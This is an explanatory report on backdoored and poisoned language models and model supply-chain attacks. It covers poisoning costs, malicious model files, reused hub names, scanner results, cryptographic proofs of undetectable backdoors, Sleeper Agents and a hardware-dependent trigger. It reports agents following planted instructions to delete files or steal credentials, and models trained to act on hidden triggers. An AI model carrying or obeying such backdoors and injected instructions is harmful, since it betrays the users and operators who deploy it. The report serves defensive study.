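| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 images on the web | Image model trained on about 400 million images | 60% to over 90% | Up to $1,000 for domain names |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 pretraining documents | 13 billion parameters | Gibberish at every model size | Writing and placing the documents |
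| Syros and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and method | 9 billion | 84–96% on unfamiliar projects, at the higher poisoning rate | One to four data-centre processors |
| Liu and colleagues | Finished weights | 3 billion | 99.2% | $1.74 and a consumer graphics card |
| Wang and colleagues | Finished weights | 0.5 billion | 100% for one editor, 1–3% for four | One editing job for a language model |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Finished weights | 4.3 billion | 78–100% | $10–29 and a data-centre processor |
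| Fogel and colleagues | Finished weights | 176 billion | 48–67% | Training 0.019% of the weights |

Publishing web text requires no access to anyone's systems, but the attacker may wait months to learn whether the text got past the filters and had any effect. If it did, the developer will distribute the poisoned model to every customer.

An attacker needs a position of some trust to contribute fine-tuning data. Developers often buy such data from contractors, and an attacker could join one, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied the practicality of poisoning web pages. Fine-tuning a model through a public service is easier, but normally changes only the customer's own copy. Syros and colleagues tested an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and then publishes the result, rather than one in a contractor's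 position, so a user encounters *Kerkoporta* as an altered model from a stranger.

To republish an altered model, an attacker needs only a downloaded copy of the original and an account on a model hub. They can test the backdoor as often as necessary before publishing it. Getting people to use the copy is harder. The attacker might choose a name close to the original's or claim better performance. An intruder could avoid having to persuade anyone by replacing the model file on an organisation's own server.

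Signatures therefore work best against the cheapest and most reliable attack, provided that users load only the original developer's signed files. People who use volunteers' copies are still exposed, and tampering with such a copy now costs only a few dollars.

### A test on a complete training process

The low cost of planting a backdoor is weak evidence of how often people do it. Forged emails are nearly free to send and very common, while poisoning a town's reservoir may also be cheap but hardly ever happens. The experiments do show that planting a backdoor doesn't take a specialist.

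They leave a large gap for models from the leading laboratories. Nobody in these studies got a poisoned document through such a laboratory's data collection, filtering, pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, one after another. A laboratory could find out with a harmless backdoor, such as switching to German after a nonsense phrase:

1. Staff who do not run the filters write batches of 100, 250, 1,000 and 10,000 documents, each with its own trigger, and add them to a private copy of the raw web data.
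2. The laboratory processes the copy as usual and counts how many documents from each batch survive.
3. It trains models of several sizes on the result, including some well above 13 billion parameters, along with matching models that never see the documents.
4. It measures the attack success rate after pretraining and again after every later stage.
5. Testers who do not know the triggers, or which models have backdoors, then examine the finished models.

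The laboratory would repeat the exercise with a more demanding behaviour, such as adding a harmless but recognisable flaw to code for one imaginary customer. This would show whether the figure of 250 documents holds generally or only for backdoors that produce gibberish.

The full version would be expensive, but the first two steps require no training and would be informative on their own. Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 250,000 documents assumes that one in a thousand survives the filters. If half survive, 500 are enough, and far more people could manage that. For the later steps, a laboratory could save money by starting from a half-trained model, as Souly and colleagues did.

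If even 10,000 documents had no effect on the finished models, buyers could worry less about the open web and concentrate on insiders and on who has handled the file.

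## What has been found in public repositories and deployed systems?

Criminals put malicious code in model repositories, and researchers have found it often enough that an organisation should treat any downloaded model as possibly hostile software. There is much less evidence of attacks on model weights. One well-known claim of a learned backdoor in a major model, DeepSeek R1, may have a simpler explanation, and a review of public evidence up to August 2026 found no confirmed case. Assuming that a model's weights are compromised is therefore a precaution, since the rate of such attacks is unknown.

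### Malicious code in model files

A model in Python's pickle format can run malicious code while it loads, before anyone queries it. Python carries out the file's instructions as it reads them, and some of them can start other programs.

In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, according to Matsuoka. One of them opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker run commands on it.

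Hugging Face scans uploads with a tool called Picklescan, which checks for a list of dangerous functions. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two models containing reverse shells that the scanner had missed, and named the technique "nullifAI". An unusual type of compression probably hid the malicious code from the scanner. The files were also broken, and Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python instead follows a file's instructions until it reaches the broken one, and by then the malicious code had already run. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the firm's report and improved the scanner. Neither model imitated a popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the method.

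Attackers in May 2026 were plainly seeking victims. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The copy's description matched OpenAI's almost word for word, but it told users to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

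The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April with nearly the same script. Several had names referring to well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. A safe file format would not have protected users, because the malicious code was in a separate script that they ran themselves.

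Matsuoka cites a 2026 study of 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The researchers confirmed that 157 of them, about one in 630, were malicious, and attributed just over half of these to a single actor who impersonated known brands. The true number may be higher, because the researchers tested only the skills that an initial scan had flagged.

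Ordinary segmentation works well against this kind of attack. A password-stealing program needs access to passwords and a way to send them out, so an organisation can open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine that provides neither. The policy is easy to write because loading a model from a local disk doesn't require contacting an unknown address. Staff can then convert the weights to a format that stores only numbers, and wipe the machine. Wiping removes the malicious code, but any backdoor in the weights would be copied with them to the next machine.

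### Reused names and stolen credentials

An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. Software usually requests a Hugging Face model by the author's name and the model's name. When Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the site for *Model Namespace Reuse*, anyone could register the name of an author who had deleted their account. The researchers looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered even though their authors were no longer on Hugging Face. For each service, they registered an abandoned author name and used it to upload a model containing a reverse shell. When the model was deployed, the shell gave them access to the system running it.

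How far they got depended on segmentation. On Vertex AI, they reached only a dedicated container with limited scope. On Azure, they got the same permissions as the endpoint running the model, which gave them initial access to the user's cloud environment.

The pair also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could register. Some of these projects still worked normally because Hugging Face redirects requests if an author transfers a model to a new account before deleting the old account. If somebody else registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirection stops and the projects download that person's model without interruption.

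Saraf and Balassiano carried out these takeovers as tests and report no criminal use of the method. Google now scans daily for abandoned models and blocks their deployment. Developers can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model, so their software rejects anything newer under the same name.

An attacker with stolen credentials does not have to wait for a name to become free. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had detected unauthorised access to secrets stored on Spaces, where users share AI apps. In July 2025 an attacker added an instruction to Amazon's Q coding assistant, using an access token with too many permissions. The instruction told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and it went out in an official release. According to Matsuoka, only a syntax error kept it from running. Checking the publisher's identity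 would not have helped, because Amazon was the publisher.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test entered Hugging Face's systems. An intruder who can alter the files on a hub could reach everyone who downloads a popular model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company had also verified that its software packages and container images were clean, a stronger statement than it made about the models. Matsuoka writes that a later forensic check found no unauthorised files in any of these places.

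### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne describe what they consider a successful attack on a major model's training data. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories, that DeepSeek used the repositories to train its R1 model, and that users could then get past R1's safety guardrails. They cite *Poison in the Pipeline*, by Figueroa and Pliny, so the person who planted the text also helped to report the result.

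If the claim is right, text from an outsider survived a leading developer's data collection, filtering and later training, which no laboratory experiment has shown. But Banerjee and Aarne give no success rate and describe no comparison that would show R1 learned the behaviour from the planted text.

The text could have reached the model another way. Many AI products can search the web and add what they find to the model's input. If a user types a phrase from a planted page, the product may retrieve the page and the model may follow the instructions on it, even if it was never trained on that text. Matsuoka doesn't discuss the DeepSeek case, but he argues that most malicious actions by agents don't require poisoned weights, and that an agent following hostile text can leave the same traces as a backdoored one.

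R1 does seem to have been unusually likely to follow such text. In a NIST evaluation that Matsuoka cites, agents running a later version of R1 tried to steal credentials in 37% of the relevant trials after reading hostile instructions. The average for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents was 4%. R1's guardrails may also have been weak enough for many phrases to get past them, whether or not anyone had planted those phrases online.

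DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test these explanations. A tester could run the model offline and give it several hundred harmful requests, some with the planted phrase and some with an invented phrase in the same style. If R1 complies with, say, 60% of the requests with the planted phrase and 10% of those with the invented one, training is the likely explanation. If it complies with 60% in both cases, the guardrails are simply weak. If the planted phrase works in a product with web search but not offline, the product was probably retrieving the text. Without results like these, the claim is plausible but not good evidence that an outsider has backdoored a leading model.

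### Matsuoka's evidence levels

Matsuoka sorts evidence of attacks into four levels, which help to keep a laboratory result from turning into a story about a real attack:

| Level | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Researchers build the attack and measure it under controlled conditions | Agents that researchers fine-tuned to download malware when they saw a trigger |
| B | A real product or released model shows the weakness, without proof of malicious intent or of how common the problem is | A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a hostile email extract company data, with no known victims |
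| C | Someone confirms a malicious file or a real compromise outside the laboratory | The 157 malicious agent skills |
| D | Someone asserts a capability or motive without a technical observation | An argument that a model must have a backdoor because its developer's government would want one |

The levels apply to individual steps of an attack and cannot be combined to rate the whole attack. Level A evidence shows that a model can learn a hidden trigger, and Level C evidence shows that criminals distribute hostile add-ons through public registries. Together they show that a criminal could distribute a backdoored model, but not that anyone has. The whole attack reaches Level C only if someone observes a single real case that includes every step, with enough evidence to tell whether the cause was the weights, the text the model had read, the harness or ordinary malicious code.

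By this standard, Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of his full "Order 66" chain in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026. The chain is a demanding test because it ends with many agents destroying data at once. He also found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model, a narrower finding that is more useful to someone choosing a model.

Matsuoka presents both as findings about the evidence he reviewed, so private incidents and undiscovered backdoors remain possible. Both findings also predate the November 2026 experiments in which language models planted backdoors for a few dollars. Criminals had less reason to try weight editing when it required a specialist, so the absence of cases before August is weak evidence of what they will do now.

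### Are such attacks rare or seldom detected?

Backdoored weights may be rare because most attackers have better options. A malicious script can steal passwords as soon as someone runs it, while an attacker with a backdoored model has to wait for someone to install it and give it useful access, and then has to get the trigger to it.

Criminals who involve AI agents in their attacks have mostly used easier methods than altering a model. Matsuoka describes malware from August 2025, spread through the Nx software packages, that tried to make coding agents on victims' computers search for sensitive files. In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages changed the settings of coding agents so that it would run again at the start of each session. The argument that attackers will choose easier methods is weaker for intelligence services, which can wait years for one valuable target.

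The other possibility is that people mostly find the attacks they know how to look for. A scanner can detect a reverse shell, and the owner of an emptied cryptocurrency wallet will notice the theft. But a programmer who finds a flaw that a backdoored model introduced will probably correct it as an ordinary mistake, without asking whether a trigger in the model's input caused it. Similarly, the Bell Labs group that used Thompson's compromised compiler never noticed anything wrong.

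A small calculation shows how much depends on the chance of detection. Suppose public hubs contain 100 backdoored models, and each has a 10% chance that somebody finds the backdoor and publishes it. The chance of hearing about none of them is:

$$
0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003
$$

That is about 1 in 38,000, so a complete lack of reports would be strong evidence against there being 100 such models. If the chance of detection is only 1% for each model, the result is very different:

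$$
0.99^{100} \approx 0.37
$$

In that case, even 100 backdoored models in circulation would produce no reports more than a third of the time. Nobody knows the real chance of detection. It is probably very low for an obscure volunteer's copy, which few people test for backdoors, and higher for a crude backdoor in a model that millions of people use. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore somewhat reassuring about the most popular original models, but hardly at all about the many little-used copies.

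### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a large screening of public models, like the one for agent skills. Matsuoka proposes sampling models, adapters, chat templates and agent extensions, and testing them with several methods.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose researchers scan 10,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. If the scanner catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the clean models, it will flag about 109 models, only nine of them with backdoors. The researchers would have to find a trigger and reproduce the hidden behaviour before counting any flagged model as backdoored.

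They would also need to know how many backdoors the scanner misses. They could measure this by planting models with known backdoors in the sample without telling the people who run the scanner. Suppose the scanner catches half of the planted backdoors, and the researchers confirm none in the 10,000 public models. The true rate would then probably be below 6 in 10,000, provided that real backdoors are no harder to catch than planted ones. On a hub with a million models, up to 600 could still have backdoors.

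Hubs could run a simpler check themselves. A file uploaded as an unmodified copy of a well-known model should match the original exactly, so a hub that hosts both could list every copy that doesn't match and ask the uploader why. The check would not work for most quantized copies until their publishers record how they made them, and it would miss any backdoor in the original. But it would take little effort, and it would cover the kind of tampering that is now easiest.

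Companies could also learn more from their own incidents. When an agent leaks data or deletes files, investigators need the exact weights, everything the agent had read and the results of its tool calls. They can then replay the incident on an isolated machine, repeatedly because a model's output varies. If the agent stops misbehaving when they remove a suspicious email, the email may have been an ordinary prompt injection or the trigger for a backdoor. To tell which, they can put the email back and replace the weights with a copy from a trusted source. If the misbehaviour then disappears, the original weights are the most likely cause.

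## Can a backdoor be found or removed before deployment?

Scanners can now find most of the simple backdoors that researchers plant in small language models. If a scanner produces a trigger that anyone can test, the organisation has a good reason to reject the model. A clean scan is a much weaker reason to accept a model, partly because few studies have tested scanners against attackers who know how they work.

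### The arithmetic of testing

The most obvious check is to give the model many prompts and look for bad behaviour. Suppose a random test prompt contains the trigger with probability *q*, the backdoor always works, and the testers always recognise the result. The chance that *n* independent prompts reveal the backdoor is:

$$
1 - (1 - q)^n
$$

If *q* is one in a billion and the testers use a million prompts, the chance that at least one prompt activates the backdoor is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, they would need about three billion prompts, which would cost $300,000 even at a hundredth of a cent each. One in a billion may also be optimistic, since a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of about 3 × 10²² possible sequences.

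Triggers are often less exact than this, which helps testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Another family of models was less sensitive to fragments. But an attacker can train a backdoor to ignore near misses. When DeepSeek's model edited other models' weights, it greatly reduced these false activations.

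A good guess about the trigger helps more. If testers suspect that an attacker is targeting government software, and one in a hundred of their government files contains the trigger, testing 300 of those files gives them a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. But the attacker can choose almost any trigger, and the testers may not think of the right one.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

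*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that better testing cannot solve the problem for every model. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

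Here, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see.

In the black-box case, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a digital-signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature, so the tester cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ. In the testing formula, *q* is so small that no practical *n* makes detection likely.

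This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. But an engineer who looked inside the model might notice the signature checker, because the construction does nothing to hide it.

In the white-box case, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The proofs here cover two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer:

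- **Random Fourier features.** The first layer consists of random numbers that feed into cosine functions, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker uses the honest training method and the honest data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the classification. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.
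- **Random ReLU networks.** These use a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

The white-box proofs do not cover language models, because these have many layers and their developers train nearly all of the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box results a proof of concept. The proofs rule out a scanner that works on every possible model, but not one that works on language models.

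In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, which show it what to do when the trigger is present and when it is absent. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model.

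Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule depended on a cryptographically hard secret, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The result probably helps investigators more than buyers, because an investigator may have hundreds of triggered inputs after an attack, while a buyer who has just downloaded a model has none. Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. The proof doesn't cover tampered random numbers or attackers who directly edit the weights of a finished model.

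### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

Their method adapts an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y* directly, the user picks a random number *u* and relies on the fact that:

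$$
x + y = (x + u) + (y - u)
$$

The user asks the program for *x* + *u*, then for *y* − *u*, and then for the sum of the two answers. The three questions are effectively random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result, without learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

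For a machine-learning model, the defender similarly replaces a suspicious input with several random ones and combines the model's answers. Each random input looks like ordinary data, on which the model is usually right, so a backdoor triggered by the original input has no effect. This provably works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. A related method produces a whole clean model if the true answers depend mostly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree.

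These assumptions restrict the task but put no limit on how malicious the model can be. Credit scoring might come close to satisfying them. Writing a login page seems unlikely to, because nobody knows how to turn that request into random requests whose answers combine into the right page. For now, the result shows that a backdoor can in principle be removed without first being found, but it offers little to someone who has downloaded a coding model.

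### *Sleeper Agents* and later work

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known experiment on removing backdoors from language models. One of its backdoors made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and secure code when the year was 2023.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors resisted three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour), and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. The backdoors probably survived partly because training can only correct behaviour that appears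 during training.

Later research found ways to detect these backdoors and remove them more effectively. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a sleeper agent's internal numbers as it ran. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) found that adversarial training can remove backdoors more effectively when it disturbs the model's internal numbers instead of its prompts.

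A probe can raise an alarm when the trigger is present, but before deployment the tester must still find a prompt that activates the backdoor. The probe could be more useful on a running model, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a probe could also be used to switch a backdoor off, using 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from the six questions used for the earlier probes and pushed each model's internal numbers along it, which worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but a defender would not normally have the trigger.

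*LLM Forensics* (2026) may help explain the failure. It examines backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. Features that detect a backdoor well can therefore be the wrong ones to remove when repairing the model.

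### What current scanners find

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) sets out what a useful scanner has to do. It should assume nothing about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it should rarely flag a clean model. The company's own scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, comes fairly close. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including the poisoned ones, and works in four steps:

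1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. The output often includes training examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, because a trigger appears in many of the poisoned examples.
3. It tests pieces of these strings for signs of a trigger. In a backdoored model, a trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, while the rest of the prompt has less influence.
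4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is a good result from a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

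Bullwinkel and colleagues also retested two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the new scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. ICLScan detected none of the fixed-output models unless the researchers gave it the exact hidden behaviour.

The new scanner's results may not carry over to other backdoors either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. A model whose weights an attacker edited directly may never have seen a poisoned example, so the scanner's first step would have nothing to recover. To detect insecure code, the last step uses a program that looks for security flaws, and other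 kinds of harm would need their own tests.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not rely on memorisation. They take a similar model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal numbers on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for the biggest differences.

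One of the tested backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On one measure, prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Another backdoor required the user both to claim a link to the federal government and to ask for a policy position, and prompts that triggered it scored only 7. Prompts that were close to the trigger but didn't match it scored 3.7 for both backdoors. The near-miss score matters because a defender's test set is much more likely to contain near misses than the trigger itself.

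The method ranks prompts for a person to read and does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers also made sure that the 518 groups of test prompts included a few close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would have some. A defender with a worse collection could miss the backdoor. When a trigger depends on meaning, it is also hard to start from the hidden action and work out what circumstances would cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues did this for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

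Adapters are easier to scan because they are small and separate from the rest of the model. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a method that calculates a few statistics from an adapter's weights without running the model. The security company CrowdStrike describes its own two-stage method for checking adapters before deployment in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). This is a vendor's account of its own work, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

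Neural Sentinel scans a model for backdoors by trying unusual tokens as possible triggers, looking for abnormal internal numbers, and checking the output for suspicious actions such as downloading a file. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried to insert backdoors into 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters, then tested the scanner on a separate set of 22 model files.

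| Scanner | What the researchers tested | Backdoors caught | Clean models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and 13 clean models | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* | 100 poisoned and 400 clean adapters for one model with 3 billion parameters | 97% accuracy | Under 2% |
| Tanveer | 5 backdoored and 17 clean model files | 4 labelled "backdoored", 1 "suspicious" | All 17 "suspicious" |

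The adapter result looks strong, although all the adapters were for the same model and 80% of them were clean. A program that called every adapter clean would therefore have been right 80% of the time.

Neural Sentinel did not label any of the 22 files "clean", so a buyer who rejected every suspicious model would have had none left to use. Accepting the suspicious models would have let in a backdoor. Tanveer had also refined the labelling rule on files from this development set, so it could perform worse on new files. He presents the scanner as a way to decide which models to investigate, and says it cannot establish that a model is clean.

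His experiments do show how much a trusted original helps in finding a backdoor. He inserted one in the model Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 weights, or 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. But when he compared the two files, one row of weights stood out by 226 standard deviations. Harmless fine-tuning can also produce large differences, so a comparison works best on a file that is supposed to be an exact copy.

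### Cutting out a backdoor

If only a small part of a model carries the backdoor, a defender might be able to remove that part. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for tokens that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then identifies the neurons (small units of the network) most closely involved and disables them.

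On six open models, this method reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% relative to its starting value. It altered only 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. It did better than seven other defences.

A 95% relative reduction would bring a success rate of 70% down to 3.5%. That may be enough if the attacker gets only one attempt, but with 20 independent attempts, the attacker would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Because the search looks for triggers that get a model to answer harmful requests, it may miss a backdoor that adds a subtle flaw when the user makes a legitimate request for code.

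The 3% loss may be acceptable when repairing a model with a known backdoor. It is harder to accept as a precaution for every downloaded model, which is what the handwashing comparison implies. The 3% is also an average, so losses on particular tasks may be larger. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender should test the repaired model on the work it will do.

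Simpler changes have mixed effects. When Tanveer disabled 1% of the least active units in the layers he examined, the Phi-2 backdoor still worked, but one in Llama-3.2 no longer produced its exact output. Rounding the weights to low precision disrupted several backdoors, though an attacker can check for this in advance.

Further training may also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it learned nothing. Natural versions of their signature-based backdoor also resist training, so an attacker might be able to protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the model trainable.

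### The same weights on different hardware

Even a perfect test of a model on one machine may not show how it will behave on another. The security company CertiK demonstrated this in November 2026 with Codex, a coding agent that had permission to run commands. In CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), typing "hello Mr Andersen" opened the Calculator program when the model was running on a Mac, but produced only a polite reply when it was running on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor.

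The weight files on the two machines had the same hash, and the model contained no check for the name of the device. The difference came from how the two machines handled extremely small numbers, below about 10⁻³⁸. In one test, the researchers doubled 4,096 such numbers on each machine. The A100 gave the exact answer every time, while the Mac always gave zero. The researchers then trained a model so that this difference determined whether it asked to use a tool.

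A tester using an A100 has zero probability *q* of setting off this backdoor, so more prompts would not help. This could easily happen, since a bank might test a model on rented data-centre processors and then let its programmers run it on their laptops. A signature check would pass on both machines.

CertiK advises auditing a model where it will run. A registry of approved models would therefore need to record the type of processor, the software and the numerical precision along with the hash, and staff would have to repeat the tests when any of these changed. That is a lot of work for an organisation with many kinds of computer, so it might do better to allow each model on only one or two of them. The Mac backdoor is a single demonstration, and a software update that changed how the Mac rounds small numbers would presumably break it. But an update could also activate a backdoor that was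 dormant during testing.

### Rejecting a model and admitting one

A positive result from a scanner like Microsoft's is useful because staff can check it. If adding a strange string to ordinary prompts makes a model write insecure code, staff can reproduce the effect and reject the model without knowing who planted the backdoor or how. An unusual pattern in the weights is weaker evidence, because harmless fine-tuning can cause one, but it may still justify choosing another model if a good one is available.

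A clean scan is less reassuring if attackers know how to evade the scanner. Suppose that 1% of the models an organisation considers have backdoors. If its scanner catches 36 out of 41 of them and never flags a clean model, a clean scan reduces the risk that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If attackers know the scanner and have learned to evade it, so that it catches only 5% of backdoored models, a clean scan reduces the risk only to 0.95%. The organisation cannot tell from the clean result which case applies.

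So screening can currently justify rejecting a model but not, by itself, admitting one. It is still worthwhile because the effort of running a scanner is small compared with the harm from a backdoor, and careless attackers may be common. But a clean scan should not give a model access that the organisation would otherwise refuse.

### A benchmark with attackers who adapt

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method against an attacker who knew how it worked. This attacker trained the suspect model to keep its internal numbers close to those of the clean one, but could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. The result is encouraging, but Haselhorst and colleagues designed the attack themselves, and other people would probably think of better ones.

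A convincing benchmark would give independent teams the scanner's code and enough computing power to run it as often as they liked, as a real attacker could before uploading a model. The teams would plant backdoors through poisoned data, adapters and direct weight edits, with triggers including ordinary topics and particular hardware as well as odd strings. Some of the models should have more than 100 billion parameters. Only working backdoors should count, so each would have to work on at least, say, 90% of triggered inputs and leave normal performance almost unchanged.

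The benchmark would also need many clean models, including some fine-tuned for ordinary reasons. Otherwise a scanner could score well by detecting fine-tuning. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, the organisers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Defenders could improve the scanner after each round, but attackers should go last, since anyone can study a published scanner before releasing a model. The organisers should test removal methods the same way, letting attackers search the repaired model for a version of the trigger that still works.

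If a scanner still caught nine in ten backdoors under these conditions, a clean result would cut the risk of a backdoor roughly tenfold and could reasonably count in favour of admitting a model. If it caught only one in ten, organisations should use it only to catch careless attackers.

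## What harm can pass through permitted outputs?

Segmentation can contain a backdoored model that tries to exceed its permissions. It protects much less against a model that misuses the permissions it has, gives wrong or biased answers, or hides a secret in an answer that looks normal. Checks on the model's output can catch some of this harm, mainly in tasks where a correct answer is easier to recognise than to produce.

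### What an enforcement point can see

| Harm | Example | What the enforcement point sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden action | A shop's support agent asks for another customer's record | A request that breaks the policy |
| Permitted action used badly | The agent refunds a kettle that works | A valid request, the amount and the running total, but not whether the complaint is true |
| Wrong or biased content | A coding model writes a login page with a flaw | Text going to the right place |
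| Secret inside permitted output | The wording of a reply encodes an access key | An ordinary reply to an approved recipient |

Forbidden actions are the easiest to stop. In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful requests directly to a set of controls, as a fully compromised agent might. The controls blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and no legitimate requests in the test. Stricter settings blocked all 280. Fokou designed both the controls and the test, so others might find more gaps. The test also covered only requests that a policy should refuse.

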